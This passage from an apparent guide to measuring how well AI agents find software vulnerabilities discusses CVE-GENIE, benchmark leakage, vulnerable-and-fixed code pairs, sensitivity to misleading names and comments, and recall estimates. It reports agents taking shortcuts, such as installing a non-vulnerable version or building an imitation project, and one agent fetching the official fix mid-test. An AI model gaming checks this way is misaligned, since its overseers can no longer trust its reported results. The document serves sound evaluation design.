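The two columns differ because a large project usually contains several flaws, and the agent may find one that the benchmark's builders hadn't chosen. GPT-5.4 found the chosen flaw in about a third of its successes. Neither column measures recall, because the agent can stop after one flaw even if the project contains many others. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many flaws as they can, which would make the test more like a rollback.

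### Rebuilding test cases from CVE records

OSS-Fuzz keeps a triggering input for every flaw it finds, which made CyberGym possible. Most CVE records include no such input, so somebody has to rebuild the old software and reproduce the flaw. An earlier research team spent more than 3,600 hours doing this for 368 Linux memory flaws, or about ten hours each.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that uses agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. A program follows the links in a CVE record to the source code, downloads the latest affected version and collects the advisory and the fix. A model condenses this material into notes. One agent then reads the project and plans how to install it, and another carries out the plan. A third agent writes a demonstration of the flaw, and a fourth writes a script that checks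 whether the demonstration worked. For a missing permission check, the script might add a record to the database and later check whether a user without permission has deleted it.

Reviewing agents check the installation, the demonstration and the script, because the working agents take shortcuts. Some installed the newest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one. Others built a simplified imitation of the project when the installation failed. In a trial on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, removing the reviewers cut correct reproductions to eight and increased false ones by 47%. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none.

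CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77. The reproduced CVEs cover 141 weakness classes and 22 programming languages, and more than half had no public demonstration.

A test set made this way would still be skewed towards software that agents can install. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop applications. It works only from the command line, so it can't reproduce a flaw that requires someone to click through a web page. An agent's recall would probably be higher on the 428 flaws that CVE-GENIE reproduced than on all 841.

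### Answers in the training data and in the test environment

Known flaws are convenient test cases, but a model's training data may already describe them. Wang and colleagues compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team concluded that leakage from training data had no strong effect. However, GPT-4.1 was tested on only 142 later flaws and reproduced eight, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Results were similar on Shi and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which was also not statistically significant, and Opus 4.5's barely changed.

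CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025. More recent training data may include information about any of them, so the comparison is no longer possible for a model trained on such data.

Recorded knowledge can leak answers too. BUGSTONE-E2E takes its rules from fixes for CVEs published between 2022 and 2026, and the wolfSSL fixes fall within that period, so some of its rules may come from the same fixes used as answers in the test. Before a rollback test, the tester should remove every rule, advisory and patch newer than the old version.

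Agents can also find the answers during the test. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which agents had to repair 112 known bugs. One agent with web access downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another copied a related fix from the project's history almost line for line, and another read a configuration file that pointed to the answer. A good developer would also search the history, so the problem was with the test. The same would happen in a test of finding vulnerabilities if the agent had access to the internet or later commits.

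The opposite error is mistaking a fault in the test for a miss. In the Northwestern study, a hidden background check made commands stall, so the model appeared to be struggling. Telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. Testers should therefore count timeouts and failed builds separately from flaws that the agent examined and missed.

### Tests without a matching fixed version

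If a test contains only vulnerable code, an agent that calls everything vulnerable will have a recall of 100% but be useless in practice. Also testing the agent on fixed versions of the code reveals this problem, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of vulnerable and fixed code did with GPT-5.2.

When an agent produces a crash, the tester needs the fixed version to know which flaw caused it. In the CyberGym experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs still crashed the program after the fix. A tester who ran only the old version would probably have counted most of them as successes. But 18 of the 759 crashes showed that the developers' original fix was incomplete, so the benchmark's builders replaced those versions with properly repaired ones.

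When an agent only reads code, the vulnerable and repaired versions each need their own surrounding code. If a fix adds a call to a new function that checks a length, and the tester supplies the old surrounding code with both versions, the model can't see that function and can't tell that the repaired code is safe. Li, Yu and Wang (2026) report in *From SFT to RL* that some existing test collections have this fault. They also found that scoring only a yes-or-no verdict greatly overestimates models, because a model can be right for the wrong reason. Comparing CWE labels removes some of these lucky answers but introduces other errors, since one flaw can fit several related classes. Having another model compare root causes works better, though the score then depends on which model is the judge.

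In a rollback test, the tester can also run the agent on the repaired version. If the agent still reports the same problem in the same function, either the fix was incomplete or the match was accidental. This check would strengthen the wolfSSL comparison, because it matched findings by function alone.

### Names and comments that change the verdict

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* and *Words Speak Louder Than Code* both found that edits such as renaming a variable or deleting a comment can alter a verdict about a program's security, even though they don't change what the program does. An agent that depends on cues like names and comments may do well on a well-known open-source project and badly on a company's own code.

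A team can test for this with a few altered copies of its program. In one copy of the gallery's decoder, it might rename `read_keywords` to `process_block` and `length` to `n`. In another, it might keep the original names but add a false comment above the `memcpy` saying that the caller has already checked the length. The team runs the decoder's tests on each copy to confirm that it behaves as before, then runs the agent on the original and the copies. An agent that reports the overflow in the original but trusts the false comment would also miss flaws wherever a real comment is out of date.

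The comparison needs a baseline because verdicts change even between identical runs. About 7% of the Pillow candidates received different verdicts across the ten identical runs. Suppose an agent checks 200 functions, and its verdicts on 10 of them differ between two runs on the original code. If 34 verdicts differ between a run on the original and a run on the renamed copy, renaming probably accounts for about 24 of the changes.

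Li and colleagues remove all comments from their test data to reduce leakage, since a comment may mention the fix. In a real search, removing comments would be a mistake because they often state rules the code is supposed to follow. An agent can treat a comment as a claim and check it against the code.

### Estimating what the gallery team missed

Suppose the gallery team runs the rollback test on version 3.0 with the same harness and settings as the real search, and the agents find six of the 14 known flaws. With only 14 flaws, the recall estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval runs from 21% to 67%.

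The search of the current version confirmed three flaws. Dividing three by the recall of 43% suggests that the program had about seven, so about four are left to find. Using the ends of the interval instead gives a range from one or two to eleven. These estimates assume that the remaining flaws are about as easy to find as those the developers have already fixed. They are probably harder to find, so the higher estimates are more believable.

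The eight misses are more useful than the estimate. For each one, the team gives the agent only the flawed function and asks again. Suppose it now recognises four. The agent missed those because of how it searched, so the harness should direct agents to that code or divide the work differently. For the other four, the team adds a description of the rule that the code breaks, and the agent recognises three more. The harness needs that knowledge in its catalogue or its set of past fixes. The agent still misses the last flaw, so finding it requires a better model or a person.

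Once the team has changed the harness to catch these 14 flaws, it can no longer use them to measure the harness fairly, because the changes were designed around them. The team should instead measure recall on known flaws kept out of this exercise, or on flaws from later fixes.
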